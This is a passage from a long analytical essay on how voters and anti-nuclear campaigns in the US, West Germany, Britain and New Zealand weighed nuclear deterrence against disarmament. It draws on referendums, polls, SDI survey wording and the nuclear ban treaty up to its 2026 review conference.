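The American referendums of 1982 were about nuclear weapons alone, so they avoid some of these problems. Wisconsin voted first, on 14 September, and approved a mutual moratorium, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*. Nine more states voted on 2 November, and only Arizona rejected the proposal on its ballot. The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* interpreted Arizona's vote as agreement with Reagan that a halt would leave the country in an inferior position.

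California's measure required the governor to write to the President and other officials, urging them to propose that both superpowers immediately halt the testing, production and further deployment of nuclear weapons "in a way that can be checked and verified by both sides". Oregon's measure used the same words. Massachusetts voters decided whether to ask for vigorous negotiations on a moratorium and reductions "with appropriate verification", according to the ballot text published by the City of Somerville. Montana's measure was different. Ballotpedia's *War and peace on the ballot* lists it under the placement of missiles in the state. Arizona's would also have created a "Peace Sunday" each May, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*.

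The margins varied widely. The table's vote counts come from UC Law San Francisco's *Nuclear Weapons. Initiative Statute* (1982) for California, and from Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)* and its pages on Rhode Island's Proposal 10 and North Dakota's Measure 7.

| State | Yes | No | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 66.0% | 34.0% | 1.89 million |
| Rhode Island | 58.7% | 41.3% | 0.29 million |
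| North Dakota | 58.4% | 41.6% | 0.24 million |
| California | 52.3% | 47.7% | 7.40 million |

In these four states together, 55% voted yes, a figure that mostly reflects the close result in California. National polls had put support for a mutual freeze at up to 77%. Californians may have been less keen than other Americans, but they had also heard a determined campaign against the measure. In July Reagan had told an audience there that a freeze would make the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". The official arguments against it came from a retired admiral and a former Reagan aide, who led the Committee for Verified Arms Reduction. A retired Air Force general, a former assistant defence secretary and a Nobel-winning physicist signed the case for the freeze.

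Voters could support the Freeze and still believe in deterrence, since it would have left existing weapons in place. They could also vote yes without accepting any immediate risk, because the measures had no power to change national policy. The referendums are good evidence that most voters in these states wanted a freeze by both sides, but it is hard to infer from them what those voters would have given up to get one.

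Congress was as willing as the voters to combine a freeze with deterrence. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Republican-controlled Senate blocked it. Later that month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new land-based missile with up to ten warheads, with support from some members who had just voted for the freeze.

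The MX had given campaigners an apparent victory the previous December, when Congress held up money for the first five missiles. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the Freeze movement with stimulating this rebellion and wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. TIME found that 51% of the public opposed producing the missile and 35% were in favour. But Congress had withheld the money only until the administration found a better way of basing the missiles, because critics doubted that they could survive a Soviet attack. A firm believer in deterrence could have voted the same way, since a missile that the enemy can destroy on the ground is a poor threat of retaliation.

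Reagan was re-elected in November 1984 with 59% of the vote. His opponent, Walter Mondale, had supported the Freeze and won about 41%. If support for a freeze was still around 77%, at least 36% of voters must have favoured it and voted for Reagan anyway. The economy was growing strongly. Reagan had also been saying since 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", so supporters of the Freeze could vote for him without thinking they were voting for nuclear war. For most of those who did, the Freeze was evidently not important enough to decide their vote, though some may have trusted Reagan more than Mondale to negotiate a freeze.

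### West Germany in March 1983

West Germans voted on 6 March 1983, eight months before the first Pershing II missiles arrived. Helmut Kohl had become Chancellor the previous October, when the small Free Democratic Party left its coalition with the Social Democrats, mainly over economic policy, and joined his Christian Democrats. Kohl was ready to accept the missiles if the superpowers failed to reach an agreement. The Greens promised to refuse them. Hans-Jochen Vogel, the Social Democratic candidate, made no such promise but hoped that negotiations would make the missiles unnecessary.

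The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party won 48.8%, up from 44.5% in 1980, and the Free Democrats won 7.0%. The Social Democrats fell from 42.9% to 38.2%. The Greens won 5.6% and entered the national parliament for the first time. Kohl could reasonably say that voters had known his position when they elected him.

But voters also had other reasons to choose Kohl. More than two million people were out of work, and the previous government had collapsed during an argument about the economy. Anyone who wanted to reject the missiles outright had to choose a new party that most West Germans did not want in government. In the August poll described earlier, only 37% thought the Pershings should come if the Soviet SS-20s stayed. Kohl's coalition had won 55.8% of the vote in March, so unless opinion had moved a good deal in between, at least 19% of voters had backed it without endorsing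 the missiles on those terms.

The Social Democrats rejected deployment at a special conference in November, so the March election did not test their new position. Parliament approved the missiles a few days after the conference by 286 votes to 226. The election had given Kohl the majority he needed, but it is weak evidence that the public felt safer with the missiles.

### New Zealand's ban and its alliance

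New Zealanders lost an American security guarantee in a dispute over nuclear weapons, and then had a chance to vote on the government responsible. The ANZUS treaty had allied New Zealand with Australia and the United States since 1951. In July 1984 New Zealanders elected a Labour government under David Lange, which barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from the country's ports. Young (1986) notes that Lange insisted he was still committed to the alliance. The American navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so the ban was very difficult for it to accept.

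Young describes the 1984 election as fought mainly on the economy, although ship visits also came up. The Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* instead credits the anti-nuclear platform with much of Labour's success. Either way, Labour voters were not knowingly choosing to lose the American guarantee, since Lange had told them they could keep the alliance.

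The choice became clearer in February 1985, when Lange's government refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan*. The ship could carry nuclear anti-submarine weapons, but officials widely believed it carried none, according to *'Nuclear Allergy'* (Mack, 1988). The United States cut off joint exercises and much of its intelligence. In June 1986 the Secretary of State, George Shultz, told Lange that the guarantee no longer applied. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand* notes that Denmark and Iceland also refused nuclear weapons on their territory, but did not ask what visiting American ships were carrying. Shultz made clear that he wanted to discourage other allies from following New Zealand's example.

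In New Zealand, the ban on nuclear-armed ships and the ANZUS alliance each had majority support. In August 1985 the National Research Bureau interviewed 2,000 people in the main towns and cities. It found that 59% opposed visits by nuclear-armed ships and 71% wanted to stay in ANZUS, so at least 30% must have held both views. Support for the alliance had risen from 60% the previous December, while opposition to the ships had hardly changed. Papers Past's *N-armed ships still opposed* (1985) also shows that opinion differed by age. Among people over 55, 44% opposed the ships and 79% wanted to stay in ANZUS, compared with 67% and 65% of those aged 16 to 34. Many of the older group could remember American forces helping to protect the country in the war against Japan, which may have made them more cautious.

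In a March 1985 poll, 77% approved of banning nuclear weapons from New Zealand. But when the same poll offered a choice between breaking defence ties with the United States and admitting nuclear-capable ships, opinion split 45% to 45%, according to The Press' *N-stance backing steady* (1985). A good part of the support for the ban therefore depended on keeping the alliance.

Lange's government appointed a committee under Frank Corner, a former ambassador to Washington, to find out what defence policy people wanted. In its 1986 poll, 72% wanted an alliance with larger countries and 73% wanted a nuclear-free defence. Donnini (1991), in *ANZUS in Revision*, reports that the two groups were mostly the same people. The most popular option, with 42%, was a non-nuclear alliance with the United States and Australia, which the Americans were not offering.

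When people had to choose between the ship ban and full security co-operation with the United States, 52% favoured a return to full co-operation and 44% favoured keeping the ban, according to Papers Past's *Anti-nuclear legislation has only minor changes*. This undermines Lange's claim that New Zealanders did not see nuclear protection as any sort of assurance, although some may have valued friendship with the Americans, or military exercises, more than the nuclear umbrella itself.

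Corner complained that the public had never understood how serious the situation was. Papers Past's *N.Z. will be without allies* reports that Australia had just told New Zealand that it could not expand their defence relationship, and that Corner warned the country would stand alone. Kevin Clements, another member of the committee, interpreted its poll differently. He said that most New Zealanders wanted the government to pursue both aims, and that 92% rejected stationing nuclear weapons in the country, according to The Press' *Statistics use on N-links challenged* (1987). Both men had a point, since people clearly wanted both aims but could not have them together for the time being.

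Labour won the election of August 1987, two months after putting the ban into law, despite high unemployment and inflation. Mack finds that ANZUS was not a major issue. The opposition National Party had also tried to present itself as anti-nuclear, so voters who wanted the alliance back could not be sure that a National government would restore it. The ban also helped Lange within his own party by reducing left-wing anger at his free-market policies. Lange may have been less certain about the ban than he sounded. *Friendly fire* describes a meeting at which the Australian Prime Minister, Bob Hawke, told Lange that he did not seem convinced by his own arguments, and Lange agreed.

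In 1989, 52% of New Zealanders said they would rather break defence ties than admit nuclear-armed ships, according to NZHistory's *New Zealand goes nuclear-free*. The change since 1985 may be partly due to wording, since "nuclear-armed" sounds worse than "nuclear-capable". But New Zealanders had also lived without American protection for three years and seen no obvious disaster. Nobody had attacked them, and Mack notes that trade with the United States had grown.

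This could not have reassured West Germans much. Even American officials saw no direct Soviet threat to New Zealand, and Soviet surface warships did not operate in the South Pacific. In the earlier model, the chance of invasion or blackmail was very low with or without American protection, so r was close to s and the ban reduced security only slightly. Lange also said he could not believe that the Americans would stand by if someone attacked his country. Still, about half of New Zealanders hesitated to give up the alliance, and people living near the Soviet army would probably have hesitated more.

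### How the losing parties responded

Politicians have a strong interest in knowing which policies lose votes, and after election defeats, parties in Britain and New Zealand changed their nuclear policies in opposite directions. British Labour abandoned unilateral disarmament in 1989, and New Zealand's National Party had accepted the nuclear-free policy by 1990. Each moved towards what polls showed most voters in its country wanted.

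The next election each party fought does not show how much its nuclear policy affected the vote. National won in New Zealand in 1990, when Labour was deeply unpopular after years of economic upheaval. British Labour lost again in 1992, although its share rose to 34.4%, and by then the Soviet Union no longer existed. The rise in British concern about defence between 1979 and 1983 is better evidence, although the Falklands War may have contributed to it. Few people had voted on nuclear protection while both main parties offered it, but many more considered it once Labour proposed to remove it.

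## Campaign records: how the movements answered the security argument

Anti-nuclear campaigners knew that many people who hated the bomb also felt safer with it, and they disagreed about how to respond. Some told the public that no amount of safety could justify the weapons, or that the safety was an illusion. Others looked for demands that people could back without giving up any protection, and those demands attracted far more support.

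### Refusing the weapons whatever the cost

CND began with a moral argument. A government that deters attack by threatening to destroy cities must either be prepared to kill millions of civilians or be bluffing. CND's supporters thought it was wrong to carry out such killing or prepare for it, so Britain should give up its nuclear weapons even if they kept it safe. Anyone who accepted this had no need to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion, and no value of r in the earlier model would have changed their mind.

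CND's founders usually made the argument more hopeful. In the 1957 article that led to the campaign, Priestley suggested that Britain, which had once defied Hitler alone, could lead the world away from nuclear weapons by example. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who became CND's first president, was more willing to say what people might have to accept. He wrote in 1958 that if the only choice were between Communist domination and the end of the human race, domination would be the lesser evil. Opponents reduced this to "better red than dead", which probably hurt CND, since most voters did not think they faced that choice.

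The campaign's designers and film-makers also focused on conscience. Cohen describes *March to Aldermaston* (1959), a documentary that volunteers made in a tone of quiet moral outrage. CND showed it at meetings around the country to motivate its own activists.

The best-known reply came from Aneurin Bevan, until then the hero of Labour's left wing. He told the party's conference in October 1957 that unilateral disarmament would send a British Foreign Secretary "naked into the conference chamber". He meant that Britain could do more to reduce the danger if it had something to bargain with, which is also a moral argument. The conference voted for unilateral disarmament in 1960, against the wishes of the party leader, Hugh Gaitskell, and reversed the decision a year later. Trade unions cast most of the votes, so neither result is good evidence of public opinion.

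American church leaders made a similar case twenty years later, and the Heritage Foundation collected their statements to rebut them. In 1976 the Catholic bishops declared that it was wrong even to threaten civilian populations as a deterrent. William Sloane Coffin, a New York minister, said in 1981 that merely building a nuclear weapon was a sin. When someone asked Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle about the danger of the world becoming a slave labour camp, he replied that people should trust in God. Heritage asked whether national leaders could make policy on that basis. It was a fair question, because a government has to protect people who do not share the archbishop's faith.

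Not all the churches went that far. Cardinal Terence Cooke, who was responsible for Catholics in the American forces, told his chaplains in December 1981 that deterrence was "morally tolerable" as long as the country was sincerely working with others to find something better. The bishops took much the same position in a pastoral letter in 1983. The moral objection to the weapons had become an argument for negotiating about them, which most governments already claimed to be doing.

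Moral refusal was probably best at keeping supporters. People who reject nuclear weapons on principle have no reason to change their minds when the Soviet Union invades another country, and this may be why British support for unilateral disarmament rarely fell below a fifth. But the argument had little to offer people who wanted to know how Britain would be protected after disarming.

CND's members also disagreed about how far to compromise. In 1960 Russell resigned as president and helped to form the Committee of 100, which organised mass civil disobedience. In 1962 CND published a more gradual programme, *Steps Towards Peace*, which some members saw as a retreat from unilateralism. The Cuban missile crisis that October frightened many young people, and Cohen found anguished private diaries and evidence of school strikes from that week, yet CND's influence declined afterwards. Both CND and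 the government could cite the crisis in their favour, because it had brought the world close to nuclear war but had ended without one.

### Fallout from nuclear tests

The campaign against nuclear tests could avoid the Soviet question almost entirely. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Scientists warned that fallout from such tests was spreading around the world. Strontium-90 in the fallout behaves like calcium in the body, so it could pass from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones.

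Fallout from nuclear tests was a harm at home, in peacetime, from weapons that were working as intended. Parents could picture it in a glass of milk more easily than they could picture deterrence protecting them. In January 1958, the American chemist Linus Pauling sent the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In St Louis, researchers and volunteers began asking families for their children's milk teeth to measure the strontium in them. In 1962, the American group SANE published a newspaper advertisement showing Benjamin Spock, the country's most trusted adviser on bringing up children, looking down at a small girl with concern. According to Cohen, British women had the same fears about radiation and children, including unborn children.

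The earlier model can show why this was easier to argue. Let F be the harm that a citizen expects from fallout over the ten years. Leaving aside any effect on the chance of nuclear war, a ban on tests in the open air is worth having if

F > (r − s) × C

where r is now the chance of invasion or blackmail under the ban. If both superpowers stop testing, r is hardly any higher than s, and even a modest F is enough. The citizen can think nuclear war very unlikely, admire the deterrent and still want the ban.

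Defenders of testing replied that the doses were tiny and the tests necessary. Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the American hydrogen bomb, compared the danger from worldwide fallout with that of being an ounce overweight. He and Pauling were partly addressing different questions, since a risk that may be too small for any one person to worry about can still mean thousands of deaths when it applies to everyone on earth. The claim that America needed the tests was the old security argument, which campaigners had not completely avoided.

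American polls reflected both concerns. In April 1957, about 63% of people told Gallup that the United States should stop testing if every other country, including the Soviet Union, did so too. A year later, just after Moscow announced its own halt, only about 29% wanted the United States to stop and about 60% did not. Most Americans evidently wanted an agreement and were not frightened enough of fallout to rely on Moscow's word. By September 1963, about four-fifths of the public supported that year's test ban treaty, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19.

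Campaigners deserve some of the credit for the 1963 test ban treaty, though Cuba had also given Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to reach an agreement. The movements came closest to getting what they asked for on fallout. But the treaty removed that harm without removing any weapons, and American testing continued underground at a faster rate. Parents who had objected to strontium in milk no longer had a reason to object. They had never had to decide whether the bomb protected them, so a movement that wanted disarmament next had to begin that argument almost from the start.

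### Randall Forsberg and the design of the Freeze

Randall Forsberg had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm before she founded her own institute in Massachusetts. In 1979 she suggested that American peace groups, then working on many separate causes, unite behind one demand, which she set out the next year in her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". The Heritage Foundation quotes a typical version of the demand, which extended the halt in testing, production and deployment to "missiles and new aircraft designed primarily to deliver nuclear weapons".

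Each part of the demand closed a loophole left by the others. A ban on deployment alone would have let both sides stockpile new missiles, and a ban on testing alone would have let them keep producing old designs. A complete halt also seemed likely to be simpler to check than a limit on numbers, because any new missile an inspector found would be evidence of cheating.

Forsberg started from the view that the two sides were roughly equal. They had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons between them and planned to build about 20,000 more. If each could already destroy the other, she argued, the extra weapons would add danger and cost but no protection. This argument also let Freeze campaigners tell people who believed in deterrence that they could keep it.

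Campaigners took the proposal to town meetings, churches and city councils. In March 1982, 88% of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it, and by November 1983 it had the support of more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures. Peter Sandman, a communications professor at Rutgers University and an activist himself, thought local action mattered more than information. In a 1984 interview he argued that inaction and feelings of powerlessness reinforce each other, and that people who tried some small activity would find reasons for it afterwards. He thought activists and non-activists hardly differed in their values, only in whether they believed they could have any effect.

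Sandman also thought that many people held back because they suspected the movement of being "communist", a "cop-out" or a "con". The first suspicion affected the security argument most. He compared campaigners to someone offering advice on football strategy, whom nobody trusts until they know which team he supports. He thought people needed to hear that a speaker disliked the Soviet system before they would listen. They also wanted permission from someone tough. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, and Robert McNamara, a former Defense Secretary, were useful because nobody could call them naive. Sandman stressed that these were untested speculations, but they fit the polls in which many Americans liked the Freeze and distrusted its leaders. He said that about once a month he woke in a cold sweat and wondered whether people would remember the Freeze as "the great sellout of the 1980s".

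When people objected that the Russians could not be trusted, Sandman replied that countries do not sign treaties unless they can detect important violations, so verification has to depend on technical means rather than honour. But he recognised that some people feared more than cheating. They thought the Soviet leaders were so alien that they could not be relied on even to follow their own interests. Satellite monitoring could not reassure someone who believed this, but the belief is hard to reconcile with supporting deterrence, since a threat of retaliation works only on an enemy who wants to survive.

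Heritage found it "hard to tell" what the movement's position on deterrence was. This ambiguity helped the movement because pacifists and retired CIA directors could support the same proposal for different reasons. Heritage named the proposal's simplicity as one of its main selling points. But the ambiguity also let opponents claim that the movement's leaders were hiding their real aim, since many leaders clearly hoped to abolish nuclear weapons.

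### Whether the moderate demand conceded too much

Sandman described two camps in the movement. Groups that used the word "peace" tended to envision a world without enemies. Groups that preferred "arms control" thought the rivalry with Moscow was real, set five-year goals and worried that "peace" sounded left-wing. The initials "C.D." meant congressional district to arms control groups and civil disobedience to many peace groups.

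The more radical camp thought the Freeze accepted far too much, because it would not have ended the threat to use existing weapons. Some established arms control experts had the opposite complaint. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser and a critic of Reagan's policies, thought the issues were too complicated for a simple halt on both sides.

Congress then weakened the demand. Forsberg had asked the superpowers to adopt a freeze, but the resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced in March 1982 asked them to "decide when and how to achieve" one. A House version in June made this an objective for the arms talks Reagan was already planning, and added support for an older treaty on missile numbers, provided that the United States could verify compliance. Even so, on 5 August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace it with wording that the administration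 preferred. The resolution that the House passed the following May still did not commit the government to start a freeze at any particular time.

A bolder demand probably would not have done better in the United States, where most people opposed even a one-sided halt. The concession on deterrence brought in voters, mayors and bishops who would never have joined a campaign for unilateral disarmament. But it also left the movement with no objection in principle to a new weapon that the government could present as necessary for deterrence, and some members of Congress voted for the Freeze and the MX missile in the same month. Sandman's defence was that people can recognise a step in the right direction without knowing every step that follows. This is reasonable if people keep campaigning after the first step, but they had failed to do that after the test ban.

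### Another way to defend the country

Forsberg thought that people would give up nuclear weapons only when they no longer feared invasion, and in 1984 she argued that countries should first confine their armed forces to defending their own territory. European campaigners had been working on the same problem. They could offer the public a different kind of protection, which in the earlier model means trying to lower r itself.

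The proposals ranged from the military to the almost utopian. In 1958 Stephen King-Hall, a retired British naval officer, suggested that Britain give up nuclear weapons and train its people to resist an occupation without violence. In the 1970s the West German researcher Horst Afheldt proposed covering the country with small units armed with anti-tank weapons, which would be too scattered to make good nuclear targets and too immobile to threaten Poland. In *Defence Without the Bomb* (1983), the Alternative Defence Commission, a group of British academics, churchmen and campaigners, favoured strong, clearly defensive conventional forces. It thought Britain should stay in NATO only if the alliance moved away from relying on nuclear weapons.

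Other campaigners hoped to make Europe less dangerous for both sides. In April 1980, the historian E. P. Thompson and others launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament (END), which called for a nuclear-free zone from Poland to Portugal. They asked for the removal of Soviet SS-20s as well as American missiles, and supported dissidents in Eastern Europe. Both positions made it harder to accuse them of working for Moscow, but half of what they wanted depended on governments that did not allow independent peace movements.

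Critics had two good objections, cost and blackmail. Cost mattered in West Germany, where nearly half the public already thought defence spending too high. Blackmail was the more serious problem, because anti-tank weapons might stop an invasion but could not counter a threat to destroy Hamburg unless the government gave way. Supporters of alternative defence answered that such threats were hard to carry out and had rarely worked, but this was again a claim about Soviet behaviour that nobody could prove. Non-violent resistance also had the weakness that it begins after the country has lost.

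Neil Kinnock ran into this difficulty in May 1987. Labour was promising stronger conventional forces to reassure people about invasion, but when a television interviewer asked what a non-nuclear Britain could do against a nuclear enemy, he talked about using the country's resources to make any occupation untenable. The Conservatives presented this as a plan for guerrilla war after a surrender.

Yet the idea of a non-nuclear defence was popular in British and West German polls. Campaigners never found out whether people would still have supported it after seeing a detailed plan and its cost. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. After that the public had less to fear from disarmament, but mainly because Soviet policy had changed.

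### Reagan's promise of a shield

On 23 March 1983 Reagan offered Americans a vision of safety that competed with the campaigners'. He hoped that his planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", would free people from depending on the threat of retaliation. Campaigners had complained for years that deterrence held whole cities hostage. Reagan accepted much of the complaint, but his remedy let the country keep its weapons and required no agreement with Moscow. In the model, a working shield would make a nuclear war less terrible without making invasion or blackmail more likely.

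Reagan had disliked depending on retaliation since before he became president. Robert McFarlane, one of his advisers, recalled that the White House saw the Freeze as a threat to its weapons programmes in Congress and possibly to Reagan's re-election. McFarlane's account shows that officials were worried about the movement, but it does not establish that Reagan meant to undercut it.

Many Americans thought they already had the defence he was promising. Graham (1986) reported in *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* that about 75% believed the country had a fairly effective defence against nuclear weapons. In August 1982, 66% did not know that it could not stop ballistic missiles. This is hard to reconcile with Fiske's finding that people no longer expected the armed forces to protect them in a nuclear war. Perhaps some respondents counted deterrence as a defence, or thought the military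 could stop some missiles but not enough to save them.

Graham collected 46 national polls relevant to SDI from May 1981 to November 1985 and found the answers extremely sensitive to wording. The table shows a selection.

| Date | Pollster | What people were asked | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1983 | CBS/New York Times | Should the US try to develop a system to destroy incoming missiles? | 67% | 25% |
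| April 1983 | Harris | Spend billions of dollars on a laser and particle-beam defence in space? | 36% | 58% |
| May 1985 | Sindlinger | Support it if it defended only US retaliatory missiles? | 61% | 27% |
| July 1985 | ABC/Washington Post | Approve of the plans, after hearing arguments on both sides? | 41% | 53% |
| September 1985 | Marttila & Kiley | Build a perfect system that stopped every nuclear weapon? | 86% | 9% |
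| September 1985 | Marttila & Kiley | Build a system to protect only missiles, key bases and Washington? | 21% | 73% |
| November 1985 | ABC/Washington Post | Approve of the plans, after hearing arguments on both sides? | 55% | 38% |

People liked the idea of protection but not its cost, and they wanted to be protected themselves. When Marttila & Kiley made it clear that a limited system would leave most places undefended, support was 65 points lower than for a perfect shield. Sindlinger found much higher support for a system defending only missiles, but it did not remind people that most places would be undefended, and it first asked several questions about how defenceless the country was. Wording does not explain all of the differences between polls, because approval rose by 14 points between July and November 1985 on the same ABC question.

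A few polls set SDI against the campaigners' proposals. In May 1983 Gallup told people that a freeze would stop both countries from developing anti-nuclear defences further, and 63% still favoured a freeze while 23% opposed it. A Californian poll in February 1984 asked whether a freeze or a defence that could stop nuclear missiles would do more for world peace, and 52% chose the defence while 34% chose the freeze. The Californian question assumed that the defence would work, which was the main point in dispute.

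By November 1985, 71% of the public thought it more important for the superpowers to agree on substantial cuts than for the United States to develop space weapons, while 21% thought the reverse. Yet in the same poll 52% said the country should not stop developing them even if that were the only way to get an agreement, so at least 23% must have given both answers. They may have thought that Moscow was bluffing, as 48% told CBS and the New York Times that month, or they may have been unwilling to give up a possible protection for a promise. Either way, the public still valued arms control more than SDI, but SDI had given people something new that they might lose in an agreement.

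SDI did not make poll respondents feel very safe. In January 1985, 25% said that having the system would make them feel secure, and 60% said that putting nuclear weapons in space would worry them. The second question wrongly suggested that SDI consisted of nuclear weapons in space, so it probably exaggerated the worry. In April 1983, 54% favoured developing the system, but 57% expected it to speed up the arms race.

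SDI also put campaigners in an awkward position, because a common argument against it was an argument for deterrence. It held that a country with a shield might feel free to attack, so both superpowers were safer if neither could defend itself. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences was based on the same reasoning. In a September 1985 poll, 48% preferred to keep the treaty and 37% preferred to develop SDI, after hearing that the treaty made the world safer by guaranteeing retaliation. Only 36% had known of the treaty before. Campaigners who used the argument may have won some support against SDI, but they did so by telling people that the threat of retaliation kept them safe.

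### Denying that deterrence protects anyone

The humanitarian campaign made no such concession. Its supporters argued that deterrence depends on leaders, officers and machines that can fail, and that it has to keep working for as long as the weapons exist. If it failed, the radiation and the effects on climate and harvests would reach countries that had never threatened anybody. They concluded that nuclear weapons endangered everyone, including the people who thought the weapons protected them. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) reports that the ban treaty's members went further at a meeting in March 2025, saying that deterrence is founded on the existence of nuclear risk. On this view, a government that relies on deterrence has to maintain some danger of nuclear war.

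The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which began in 2007, pressed this case with the Red Cross and sympathetic governments at conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014. Campaigners had seen treaties banning landmines and cluster bombs stigmatize those weapons even among states that did not sign. Sandman had imagined a similar stigma thirty years earlier, when he compared nuclear war to cannibalism and slavery, which people still know how to practise but mostly regard as unthinkable.

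The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed in July 2017 and came into force in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host other countries' nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The ban on threats makes deterrence illegal for members. They must also help people harmed by nuclear weapons and clean up contaminated land under their control.

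On the day the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. They said that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years, and that the treaty did nothing about the security problems that made deterrence necessary. The Heritage Foundation had given the Catholic bishops the same answer in 1982, when the peace was thirty-five years shorter. But deterrence could also carry a small risk of disaster each year, and the world may have been lucky so far. The humanitarian case is strongest as a warning about that risk. It is less useful to a Pole or an Estonian who accepts the warning and wants to know what would hold back Russia instead.

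Membership has grown slowly. By the end of 2026, 75 states had joined the treaty and another 26 had signed without ratifying, so at least 21 of the 122 states that voted for it had neither signed nor joined. The members include Austria, Ireland and Malta but no NATO country.

The treaty's first review conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In a video message to the opening session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that nuclear weapons "do not make us safer" (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). A few days later Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, spoke for IPPNW (2026), an international federation of doctors against nuclear war. Finland had given up its military neutrality to join NATO in 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

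Members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Jiji Press (2026) reported that they called nuclear deterrence a mistaken idea that creates unacceptable risks and threatens everyone's survival. They agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and others willing to help, but put off setting up a trust fund. They also asked the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control as artificial intelligence enters command and warning systems.

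All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Forty-six other countries attended as observers, but Japan and NATO's members stayed away. Germany had observed the treaty meetings of 2022 and 2023. In 2026 its government told the review conference of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty that Germany had to concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence within NATO and the EU, according to the lawyers' group IALANA (2026). ICAN's German branch accused the government of managing the status quo. The campaign, which denies the value of nuclear protection, had lost ground in Germany as demand for that protection rose.

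ICAN's president, Melissa Parke, still claimed some influence on the nuclear powers. She noted that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests a week before the conference ended, and that France had just widened its law on compensation for test victims. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026) reports her claim without evidence from either government. Veterans and islanders had been pressing for both measures for years, so the timing is weak evidence of ICAN's influence. If Parke is right, the outcome would resemble that of the fallout campaign, in that governments were more willing to act on harm from tests than to question deterrence.

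Supporters of disarmament have also disagreed about the treaty. Many had wanted a full convention setting out how the nuclear powers would dismantle their arsenals under inspection. ICAN came to prefer a simpler ban that other states could agree without them. Critics feared that it would be an empty gesture and weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which, unlike the ban, includes five nuclear powers. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not done well either. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that its review conference ended without agreement in May 2026. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, negotiators had already removed or weakened draft language on the urgency of disarmament and on no first use.

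The choice of a simple ban left for later the question of how to detect cheating, one of the oldest among members of the public who favoured disarmament by agreement. Article 4 of the treaty, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires members to designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the end of a country's nuclear weapons programme. The article does not name an authority, and no nuclear-armed state has yet joined the treaty and put the article to use.

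## Historical and statistical studies of whether nuclear weapons protected anyone

Historians and political scientists still disagree about whether nuclear weapons protected anyone, though the evidence is better for some kinds of protection than for others. If the weapons did protect people, campaigners were asking the public to give up real protection, and the public had good reason to hesitate. Otherwise, campaigners had to correct a mistake that governments had encouraged.

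The Cold War ended without a war between the superpowers, and defenders of nuclear weapons treat this as their best evidence. But there was only one Cold War, and nobody can rerun it without the weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that without them the great powers would have had a 2% chance of going to war in any year, or two wars a century on average. They would still have had a 41% chance of staying at peace for the 44 years from 1946 to 1989. So although we would expect a long peace if the weapons worked, it would not be very surprising even if they had no effect.

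### Explaining the long peace

In 1986 the American historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years since 1945 "the long peace" and asked why it had lasted. His reasons included the simplicity of a world with two dominant powers and the spy satellites that let each see what the other was doing. But he thought fear of nuclear war had done most to make leaders cautious. Washington and Moscow had stopped short of war in crises over Berlin and Cuba that could easily have led to one in an earlier century.

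The political scientist Kenneth Waltz explained why nuclear weapons might prevent war when earlier weapons had not. Leaders who start a conventional war can hope to win it quickly, and they often misjudge their chances, as several did in 1914. Nuclear weapons leave them much less to misjudge, because an attacker that destroyed nine-tenths of the enemy's missiles could still lose its largest cities to the rest, and even a reckless leader can understand that. Waltz was confident enough in this argument to write in 2012 that an Iranian bomb would probably make the Middle East more stable.

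John Mueller, another political scientist, argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons had been essentially irrelevant to keeping the peace. The victors of 1945 were fairly satisfied with what they had, and they had learned from the war how destructive even a conventional war would be. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism through revolutions abroad, not by fighting the United States, which had just outproduced everyone else. Mueller compared a nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a repeat of the Second World War to jumping from the fifth floor, since the higher jump is more frightening but anyone who enjoys life will avoid both.

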